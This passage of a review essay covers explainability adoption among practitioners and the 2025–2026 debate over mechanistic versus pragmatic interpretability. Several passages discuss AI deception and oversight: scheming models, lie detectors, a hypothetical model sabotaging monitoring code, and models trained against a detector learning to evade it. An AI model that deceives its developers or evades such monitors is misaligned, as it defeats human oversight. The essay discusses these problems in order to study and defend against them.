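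Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should settle what explanations are for, which properties they need and how to test them before adding many more methods. They don't ask anyone to stop developing methods, and they exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. They also address the objection that deep learning itself advanced through ad hoc methods while theory lagged behind. They reply that accuracy in deep learning rose visibly on shared benchmarks, whereas in explainability "we lack a clear empirical signal of progress".

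This reply is good, but it supports one part of the explainability researchers' programme more than the rest. Deep learning had no agreed definitions of learning or understanding, but it did have a test. If the comparison holds, explainability researchers need good tests more urgently than formal definitions, although it is hard to write a test for something nobody has defined at all.

### A requirement for some, an extra for others

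Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed ten industry practitioners and five academic researchers who work with models that process text, such as classifiers of hate speech or insurance claims. Explainability had been a main requirement in the work of seven of the 15 and an additional feature for five. The other three said their projects had not considered it.

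The seven developers included people working in finance, in medicine and on software that matches CVs to jobs. In the medical project, users had asked to see which features the model relied on. So these developers gave explanation priority where a mistake would be serious or a customer insisted on it.

These numbers probably overstate how often explainability is a requirement, because Dhaini and colleagues invited only people with experience of explaining or interpreting such models, and 14 of the 94 they contacted expressed interest. Even in this group, more than half did not have explainability as a main requirement. Eleven of the 15 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their purposes. Their complaints included slow computation, unmaintained software packages, and the lack of any agreed way to compare two explanations.

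In *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Ten found it difficult to explain a model to people without technical knowledge, such as customers, regulators and their own business teams. Seven complained that there was no standard approach. Eight had no standard practice of their own, although some of them used Shapley values when someone asked for an explanation. One said his team usually had to write its own explanation software because nothing suitable existed.

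The practitioners also described drawbacks of explanations, and security and privacy came up most often, mentioned by nine of the 14. One, who had worked on detecting fraudulent car insurance claims, said that telling claimants exactly why the system flagged them would let honest people correct misunderstandings but also show dishonest ones how to avoid being flagged next time. He still thought that some explanation might be necessary, for legal reasons and because customers worry.

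Seven interviewees said that explainability reduces accuracy, and one said that "better explainability leads to poor results." Rudin denies that this is a general rule. The interviews can't settle the question, because they record what people believe and nobody measured the loss in accuracy. Both sides may be partly right. A developer who replaces a carefully tuned network with the first simple model they try will probably see accuracy fall, while Rudin is talking about the best simple model that a long search can find. But the belief affects what people build even if it is wrong.

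Four of the 14 said laws or regulations required them to provide explanations, a much larger share than in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. Habiba and colleagues found that requests for explainability often arise from legal requirements or after a system has failed to perform. Teams that meet the request only after deployment have to add an explanation to a model that wasn't designed to be explained.

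Developers' use of explanations has changed somewhat since 2020. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, finds that organisations have made more use of interpretability toolkits, such as IBM's AIX360, in recent years. Practitioners also no longer use SHAP and LIME only in their standard form, and increasingly adapt the explanations to show the features that matter most to a particular audience. The direction seems clear, although we can't tell from small interview studies like the ones above how many developers do this.

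### Products built on somebody else's language model

Most of these practitioners had built or trained the model they wanted to explain, usually a classifier. A newer kind of developer builds a product on a large language model that another company trained. In the most recent study of such developers, *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025. The interviewees worked on products such as software that transcribes medical consultations, personalised mathematics stories for schoolchildren and chatbots that answer employees' questions. Most of them used the model through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns text.

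The study is about evaluation, but its main finding concerns missing explanations. A product of this kind combines a model with a prompt, in which the developer tells the model how to behave, and often a retrieval system, which searches a collection of documents and passes relevant ones to the model. The interviewees collected plenty of evidence that their products made mistakes, but they could not tell which part was responsible, so they did not know what to change. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap.

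Suppose a chatbot gives an employee the wrong number of weeks of parental leave. Perhaps the retrieval system returned last year's policy, the prompt required such short answers that the model left out an exception, or the model misread the text. The developer can test the first possibility by pasting in the current policy and asking again. If the answer is correct, the retrieval system was at fault. If it is still wrong, she can change the prompt to allow longer answers, and if that fails too, she can try a different model.

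Like the best tests of explanations, this procedure changes a supposed cause and observes the effect, and it requires no access to the model's activations. However, it explains the product, while most explanation methods explain only the model. For example, a saliency map of the words in the prompt might show that the model relied heavily on "twelve weeks", but not that the phrase came from an outdated document.

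The older methods are also a poor fit for large language models, and Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees described them as infeasible at that size. Calculating Shapley values exactly, for example, requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent inputs, which means 2ⁿ runs for n inputs. A credit model with ten features needs 1,024 runs, which take moments. A prompt with 20 sentences as its inputs needs 1,048,576. Sampling 2,000 combinations would give an approximation, but at one second per answer, one after another, explaining a single reply would take more than half an hour. The developer would also have to decide how to turn each sampled reply into a number, since Shapley values divide up a score and the model returns prose.

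### Why other work comes first

Several incentives lead developers to give explanation a lower priority. The studies document developers' circumstances well, but none followed a team as it chose between explaining a model and improving it. The link between those circumstances and developers' motives is therefore mostly inferred.

**Performance is easier to measure than the quality of an explanation.** Fifteen of the 34 people in the survey did not know how to judge explanations, Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees complained about the lack of benchmarks, and Moshkovitz and colleagues list finding an equivalent of ImageNet for explainability as an open problem. It is plausible to infer that developers neglect explanation for this reason, since an engineer can prove that raising a classifier's accuracy from 91% to 93% improved it, but usually can't prove that a new explanation method is better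 than the old one.

It applies less well to products built on language models, where performance is also hard to measure. Van der Maden and colleagues report that teams building these products often rely on "vibe checks", trying the product and forming an impression. They cite earlier research in which practitioners called standard benchmarks useless for their own products, and a survey at Microsoft in which only 36.3% of teams had proper ways to evaluate what they built. These teams still work on performance. One likely reason is that customers notice a wrong answer even when nobody has a metric for it, and are much less likely to notice a missing explanation.

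**Engineers often need a fix more than they need to know the cause.** The 20 or so data scientists who had no explanation tools told Bhatt and colleagues that they wanted such tools mainly to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, which features they could drop and what further data to collect. One wondered whether his model might do as well with five features as with 60. These answers show that engineers want to know causes so that they can improve the model. They may lose interest in the cause once they have a fix that works, but this is an inference. Losing interest is reasonable when the fault is minor, but a fix that removes the symptom in 50 test conversations may leave the cause in place, so the symptom could return in later ones.

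**A new prompt or more training may take fewer resources than an explanation.** Ten of the 34 survey respondents had trouble finding the computing resources or data for explanations, and six of Habiba and colleagues' 14 practitioners mentioned slower systems or higher costs. None of the studies compared these demands with those of rewriting a prompt or retraining the model, so the claim that explanation takes more resources is again an inference. The inference is strong when the developer knows which behaviour she wants to change, because prompting takes minutes and often works better than steering. It is weak when she doesn't know what is wrong, because she can't write a prompt to fix a fault she hasn't noticed.

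Customers of a closed model cannot look inside it, a documented limit that holds whatever their motives. But developers could have built their products on a model whose weights are public. Most of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees did not use such models, apart from some experiments with small ones. Presumably they cared more about quality, cost or convenience than about access to the internals, but the study doesn't report that they weighed these against each other.

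**Explanations often benefit someone other than the company that gives them.** In Bhatt and colleagues' interviews, explanations that helped engineers went into regular use, and explanations for customers mostly did not. In the fraud case, the company bears the risk of explaining and the claimant gets most of the benefit. Companies might explain more if they gained more from it. This would fit the high priority of explanation in finance and medicine, where a firm may lose a licence or a customer if it can't give reasons. But the evidence doesn't show whether companies that don't explain their models are unwilling or unable to. The insurer with the influence functions wanted to explain its premiums, and ten of the 14 practitioners in the Stuttgart study struggled to explain models to non-technical people.

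### Product engineers, model trainers and company leaders

Nearly all of this evidence concerns data scientists and product engineers, who have a particular system to deliver and must weigh explanation against everything else that would make it work better. The companies that train the largest models may not have the same priorities.

Those companies have the access they need, and some have used the methods on their own models, as Anthropic did in its audits of Claude. Doubt about whether the methods are worth the effort is more likely to hold them back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey written largely by mechanistic interpretability researchers, that it is unclear whether current approaches are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. A manager who shares that doubt could value interpretability and still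 choose to hire the next person for the testing team.

No comparable interviews with model trainers exist, so their priorities have to be inferred from what their companies publish. This source is biased because companies tend to announce what worked. Google DeepMind's report that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority is an exception, but it concerned only one method, and the team continued other interpretability research.

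Executives want explainability in order to live up to their organisation's AI principles, according to Bhatt and colleagues, whose second group was about one-third executives. A research scientist said that "higher-ups" strongly advised and marketed it, but it sometimes became a formality. An executive who has promised customers explainable AI needs an explanation to exist, and may not ask whether it is faithful or whether anybody reads it. The engineer who has to supply it then has good reason to pick the tool that is easiest to install, as 18 of the 34 people in the survey did.

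Amodei's goal of detecting most model problems is far more demanding, and no off-the-shelf tool would meet it. His essay is evidence of what one chief executive says he wants, not of how much his company spends on it.

### Staff and spending

Budgets would be better evidence of priorities than interviews, but there are no reliable public figures for how much AI companies spend on explainability or interpretability, or for the share of their staff who work on it. None of the practitioner studies measured spending or staffing. A company that wanted to publish a figure would clearly count its interpretability researchers, but it would have to decide whether to include an engineer who spends one afternoon with SHAP, or an auditor who reads a model's chain of thought as part of a wider safety check.

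The closest thing to a measure of explainability's priority is its share of conference papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted papers about interpretability or explainability at two large conferences in 2025. They identified 108 of the 1,978 papers accepted at ACL, a language processing conference (5.5%), and 79 of the 2,871 at CVPR, a computer vision conference (2.8%). They searched using keywords and a language model, so they may have missed some.

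These shares describe published research, much of it from universities, and a company's spending could look very different. A company may publish a dozen papers on interpretability while using nearly all its computing power for training, or it may use explanations every day to debug its products and never write about it. To compare priorities properly, companies would need to report the staff and computing time they devote to understanding their models and to training them.

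## Why do interpretability researchers disagree about what to pursue?

Researchers would disagree about how to spend money on understanding models even if companies published how much they spend on it. In May 2025, two critics proposed cutting back mechanistic interpretability in general. In the first nine days of December, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team defended that aim, and David Bau of Northeastern University defended research that has no practical purpose.

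### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, gives his own opinion and not his team's in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). His goal is to fully understand how neural networks work. He admits that this may be impossible, but thinks the benefits would be large enough to justify trying.

One benefit of understanding a model's internals is being able to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that is scheming against its developers may act just like one that isn't. Gao compares someone who only observes behaviour to a programmer who makes a faulty program print a few values, guesses what they mean and tries again. A debugger would show her what the program is doing at each step, and often reveal wrong assumptions she didn't know she was making.

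He also wants knowledge that will outlast today's models. If researchers don't know why a safety technique works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Similarly, if someone fixes a program by changing settings at random, the next update may bring the fault back.

Gao points to smaller circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers traced how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit had more than 1,500 channels (over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each), and they didn't try to explain the network's other main type of layer. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also test their circuits more strictly, by checking that the behaviour survives when they replace everything outside the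 circuit with its average activation over ordinary training text, instead of over sentences of the same kind.

The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because Gao's team found its circuits in new models trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao expects that researchers can extend the technique to existing models. He next wants to build an interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which might help researchers learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He also reports that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. Gao sees this as a point in the programme's favour because it gives researchers a measure with plenty of room for improvement, but it also shows how far they are from the goal.

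Chris Olah's circuits research began with a similar hope, that patient study of neurons and weights would reveal how a network works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest list of what remains to be solved. Its stated aim is to understand the mechanisms behind networks' abilities in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. It argues that researchers must improve their methods and work out how to apply them before many of the benefits arrive. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, and Bau both co-wrote the paper and agree on what is unsolved, but they disagree about what to work on first.

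Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Biologists, he points out, aren't discouraged by their harder task. This is a good reason to try, but biologists don't expect to explain an organism completely. They explain how a particular enzyme works or why a particular drug fails, which is closer to what DeepMind's team now recommends.

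### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team starts from two goals. The main one is to make the arrival of AGI go well, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The other is for its research to be useful within about ten years.

Nobody can study future models yet, so the team works towards a "North Star", an intermediate goal that should help with those models, through a proxy task that researchers can attempt now. If the North Star is to detect deception in future models, for example, the proxy task might be to catch today's models lying about whether they faked a test. A proxy can mislead, because a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" might do very well on the benchmark but miss any real strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers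 to keep looking for ways in which a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal.

For any task, the team first tries the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and develops more complicated ones only when these fail. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called a "really boring technique" that works.

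The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of this. In 2024 it spent months improving how closely an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activations while using only a few dictionary items at a time. The error shrank, but nobody could say how useful that was. The team learned more when it began testing the autoencoders on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda concludes that autoencoders are good for finding the unexpected but work less well than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want.

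In March 2025 the team therefore gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still thought them useful, but not enough to justify the effort that researchers everywhere were putting into them. The newsletter edition of an essay in AI Frontiers wrongly reported that DeepMind was "deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability", but the version on the magazine's website mentions only sparse autoencoders. The broader change came in December, and even then the team continued to work with model internals.

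By December the team thought that near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach. Larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, and the error showed no sign of disappearing. The redundancy of large networks still made experiments hard to interpret. Models had also begun to act over many steps and use outside tools, so there was more to explain. The team suspects that a network combines some prominent, readable structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have succeeded only with the readable part. It is willing to leave the other part unexplained if it can limit the damage that part could do.

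The team asks whether this amounts to giving up and answers "Maybe?", because it has abandoned complete reverse-engineering but kept the goal it was meant to serve.

### Can anyone explain a terabyte of weights?

In their AI Frontiers essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further and argue for scaling down mechanistic research. They argue that models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that scientists don't study such systems from the smallest parts up, just as meteorologists don't track every molecule of air.

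They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave out most of an advanced model. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's abilities, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. Hendrycks and Hiscott say the explanation would omit the long tail of rare cases that follow no simple rule, and the danger often lies in those cases.

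A short explanation can't capture a large number of unrelated exceptions. Suppose a model handles n exceptions, each with a yes-or-no answer that follows from no general rule. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers, but an explanation of k bits can take only 2ᵏ forms, so it can't identify the right set unless k is at least n. If the model knows a million such exceptions, a one-kilobyte (8,000-bit) explanation can list the answers to only 8,000 of them.

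But you can't tell from a file's size how short a description of its contents could be. The network that adds modulo 113 has to get 12,769 sums right. A table of the answers takes about 11 kilobytes, yet one line of arithmetic produces them all, and Nanda and his colleagues described the network's own method with five cosines. That network could be replaced by something much smaller, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict. A large language model probably couldn't, because it has learned a great many unrelated facts, such as where particular politicians were born, that can't be worked out from a rule. Hendrycks and Hiscott are very likely right that nobody will ever summarise a whole language model in a paragraph.

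Hardly anyone is trying to explain a whole model, though. An explanation can answer one question at a time. Nanda imagines that a model has put a serious security hole into important monitoring code, and its developers need to know whether it was confused or meant to do harm. The answer might well fit in a paragraph, as a doctor can explain a fever without describing every cell in the patient's body.

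This reply concedes more than it may seem to, as a comment under Gao's essay explains. Perhaps someone who understood a model completely would not have to keep all its detail in her head, and could look up whatever she needed to answer a given question. But to be certain of the answer, she would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, and for that she needs the detail after all. The commenter asks why anyone should still call the project ambitious if she settles for an answer that is probably right.

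The reply works best for questions about something the model has already done, because researchers can change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. But whether a model would ever deceive us depends on how it would respond to every input it might receive, including ones nobody has thought of, and explaining individual cases doesn't settle that. Another reader of Gao's essay, a mathematician, wondered whether many small explanations, each valid for one kind of data, might together cover everything relevant. They might, but someone would still have to show that they did.

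The compression argument also applies to representation engineering, the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. Researchers using it look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. A single pattern for honesty is a short summary of a very large model and will also miss exceptions, so the argument gives no reason to prefer it to a circuit. The case for representation engineering has to rest on its results. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it has made models more honest and harder to attack, and has removed dangerous knowledge from them. However, Hendrycks helped develop the method, and Nanda doubts that most attempts at removal do more than suppress the knowledge.

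Their comparison with the weather is also less one-sided than they suggest. Forecasters ignore single molecules, but their equations for the movement of air and heat come from physics that other people worked out in detail. Researchers may likewise be able to find higher-level patterns in neural networks by studying the smaller parts. A reader of the newsletter edition of AI Frontiers described a study of a small language model in which 13 of 15 autoencoder features did almost nothing when removed one at a time. Some clusters of features that tended to be active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is an informal report of one experiment.

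Hendrycks and Hiscott add a warning from the psychologist Bob Rehder that people who explain something tend to look for general patterns and may overlook exceptions. This seems a fair account of how people can misuse an explanation, but it doesn't always happen. Caruana's team noticed an exceptional group, the patients with asthma, by reading its rules for pneumonia patients.

### Judging findings by the decisions they allow

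Orgad and colleagues would ask what people can do with a finding, and they don't say whether researchers should study circuits or larger patterns. They call research actionable if its insights about a model lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of goals outside interpretability.

They rate a finding on two scales. Concreteness measures how precisely researchers describe the action the finding supports, so "this could inform safety research" scores low and exact instructions score high. Validation measures how well they have tested that action. In one example that scores well on both, researchers estimated how much each demonstration in a robot's training data had helped or harmed its performance. After they removed the harmful ones, the robot achieved the best results to date with 33% of the data.

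The tests should compare interpretability methods with ordinary ones. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers grade interpretability methods "on a curve", comparing them only with each other. Publication habits encourage this, because reviewers accept papers on new methods without asking what the methods are good for, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable.

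The definition is harder to apply than it seems. Orgad and colleagues list Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 among the successes, but that audit mainly changed how the company interpreted its tests. The standard is fairly low if that change counts as a decision, but otherwise one of the best-known applications of interpretability to safety may not meet it.

Another difficulty is that research may prove useful only years later. In 2021, researchers proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory in which the model looks up stored associations. Orgad and colleagues place this research low on both scales because it recommended no particular action, yet later researchers used the idea to develop ways of editing a model's stored knowledge. A funder in 2021 could not have given the proposal credit for that. Orgad and colleagues call such exploratory work imperative and don't ask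 every project to be useful immediately. Their criterion is therefore better suited to reviewing a line of research after some years than to choosing the next project.

They also accept a wider range of uses than the DeepMind team does. They count a finding as a success if it makes a model more accurate or cheaper to run. Some safety researchers think safety is the only use that matters, and some see better performance as a risk, because the same finding could speed up the development of dangerous models.

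### The case for curiosity

In the comments on the DeepMind essay, a reader called Richard objected to its method for choosing problems. He asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had developed the theory, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He thinks this reasoning steers researchers away from important discoveries.

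Many discoveries have had uses nobody predicted. Potts lists number theory, which seemed useless until modern encryption, and neural networks themselves. But such lists leave out the curious people who found nothing, and we don't know how many there were. Another commenter replied to Richard that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Neither offered figures, which would be hard to get.

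Bau gave his defence, *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), at a workshop whose organisers had asked for his opinion of the DeepMind essay. He tells the story of Venetian glassmakers, who by 1600 were making spectacles, a practical invention. In 1609 Galileo ground their glass into better lenses and showed the senators of Venice ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then turned his telescope from ships to the sky and saw moons orbiting Jupiter.

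A reader pointed out that Galileo had long been thinking about whether the Earth goes round the Sun, so he wasn't idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story supports research guided by a large question, even one with no practical use, but not following every whim. It also fits one of the DeepMind team's requirements fairly well, because anyone with a good enough telescope could check what Galileo had seen.

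The DeepMind team recommends that researchers set a time limit on free exploration (its own target is two weeks, though it says the ideal length varies) and then look for an objective test of what they have found. If they can't find one, they should usually move on. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which ran the experiments on Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, works with fewer restrictions. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, those experiments began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. So the DeepMind team's favourite example of practical interpretability started as exploration. The DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more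 to discover by chance, and that most researchers have neither advantage.

Another objection concerns the effects of measuring everything against simple baselines. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (May 2026), Yogesh distinguishes between learning something true about how a model works and changing its behaviour in a desired way. A method can do well at one without doing well at the other. For example, a prompt might stop a model from flattering its users without teaching anyone anything about flattery, while an accurate account of how the model represents flattery might give no better control than the prompt does.

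Looking inside a model also takes more effort than prompting it. If both have to succeed by the second measure, Yogesh expects that only research that beats the baseline will survive, whether or not it leads to understanding. Over several years, this could leave the field with good tools for control and little knowledge of why they work. Gao's worry about techniques that stop working without warning would then apply to all of these tools.

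The DeepMind team's best answer is that a task can test understanding. A researcher who claims to understand a behaviour should be able to predict something about it that would be unlikely if her explanation were wrong. For example, researchers claimed that a model's refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in its activations. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with those requests, and it does.

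In a more elaborate example, a project that members of the team supervised compared a reasoning model, which works through problems at length before answering, with the base model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. When the researchers made the base model continue from "Wait", it reconsidered fairly well. They guessed that the base model already had this ability but was bad at judging when to use it. To test this, they had the base model do the writing and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. No developer would want this combination as a product, but it is good evidence about what the training had taught the reasoning model.

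This answers the claim that practical tests must reward control rather than understanding, but it only partly answers Yogesh. The team says a contribution to understanding needs only a confirmed prediction, whereas a new method has to beat the baselines. It also thinks most contributions to safety will be methods, since facts about today's models may not hold for future ones. If researchers follow the team's advice and work mainly on methods, most of their projects will still have to beat the baselines.

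### Training models to interpret models

Since the exchanges of December 2025, several researchers have tried to avoid the choice between complete understanding and practical tasks by having another model do the interpreting. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from the same month, proposes training an AI assistant on a task it can do well only if it has learned something important about a model's internals. In one version, the assistant predicts a model's behaviour from that model's activations. An encoder reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder, which sees only that list, answers people's questions. The list is meant to keep the answers tied to what is in the model, and people can read it.

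The proposal's author hopes that such an assistant would understand the model completely and give people useful answers they can often check. If it works, though, the complete understanding will be inside another neural network, and people will still get one answer at a time.

*Automated interp Research Agenda*, published by an Oxford institute in January 2026, discusses letting people question and edit models in ordinary language. It adds that someone has to check a model's own explanations against its internal mechanism, because those explanations can be unfaithful.

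Anthropic put a related idea into practice in May 2026 with natural language autoencoders, training Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. Yogesh uses this method as the main example of the trap. Anthropic acknowledges that the translation may describe structure that isn't in the activations, and that researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to which part of the text. Yogesh concludes that the method doesn't provide understanding and may fail as a safety tool. The first conclusion is fair if understanding means knowing the mechanism. Researchers could test the second by hiding a goal in a model, as Marks and his colleagues did, and checking whether the translations reveal it.

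Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training, not only afterwards, so that developers can steer what a model learns. It says that present methods give developers a late and unclear view of what a model has learned, and little control over it. Safety researchers worry about such plans because a model trained until a lie detector stops reacting may have learned to lie in a way the detector misses, rather than to stop lying.

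### What the disagreement depends on

Researchers disagree partly because they expect powerful AI at different times. If complete reverse-engineering would take 15 years, someone who sees an 80% chance that dangerous AI will arrive sooner should discount the safety benefits of that work by about 80%. The DeepMind team takes seriously the possibility that AGI is two to five years away. But agreeing on dates wouldn't end the dispute. The team says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, and one defender of ambitious work hopes that AI will do much of the research, which could make it much faster.

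People who agree about dates can still disagree about whether partial understanding is enough, which probably matters more. A team that wants one more imperfect safeguard can be satisfied with a probe that catches most lies. But someone who wants to be sure that a model isn't deceiving anyone can't ignore the part that nobody understands. The commenter who defended ambitious work also thinks practical methods are limited, because they find a warning sign and then select or train models against it, which encourages models that don't show the sign. He expects real understanding to hold up better, since developers could find and correct the cause of the problem.

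Today's successes may also be a poor guide to which methods will last. The DeepMind team found that the best available way to extract hidden knowledge was prefilling, which means writing the first words of a model's answer for it, such as "My secret is". Another commenter expects this to stop working as models get better at noticing that they didn't write those words. He would rather experiment on models trained to recognise the trick. The DeepMind team usually prefers to study behaviour that arises naturally, because a model trained for an experiment may have quirks that real models don't.

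Both camps also judge much the same record. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from more than a decade of research as "roughly nonexistent". Their assessment includes saliency maps, which don't reverse-engineer anything, so the record of mechanistic interpretability proper is shorter than they imply. Potts credits interpretability with several improvements to models. For example, researchers discovered components called induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. This helped other researchers design better alternatives to the transformer. But Potts admits that he has no success story for safety. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed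 to analyse the model's circuits to find or fix the problem.

Potts wrote this in August 2025, before Anthropic published its experiments on Sonnet 4.5, which he might have counted. Even so, the field has made little progress if judged by the safety problems it has solved, while Gao, who judges it by how much simpler its circuits have become, sees a lot. Both are right about the facts, but simpler circuits in specially trained models are weak evidence that anyone will understand a large commercial model in time to make it safer.

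The last disagreement is about what knowledge is worth, which no result could settle. Bau divides his laboratory's research into catching deceptive models, helping people learn from AI, and finding out what thinking is. He considers helping people learn the most important, and praises Schut and colleagues' chess experiment as an example, but he defends the research on thinking against the demand for practical results. Until recently, humans were the only example of rational thought available to study. AI gives researchers a second example, which they can take apart, and Bau thinks they should use it to ask what belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use.

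Someone who cares only about avoiding a catastrophe has little reason to support curiosity-driven research, except as a gamble that it will prove unexpectedly useful. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it. The team finds it hard to tell whether too many work on reverse-engineering in particular. No one in this debate has proposed what share of researchers should work on it.
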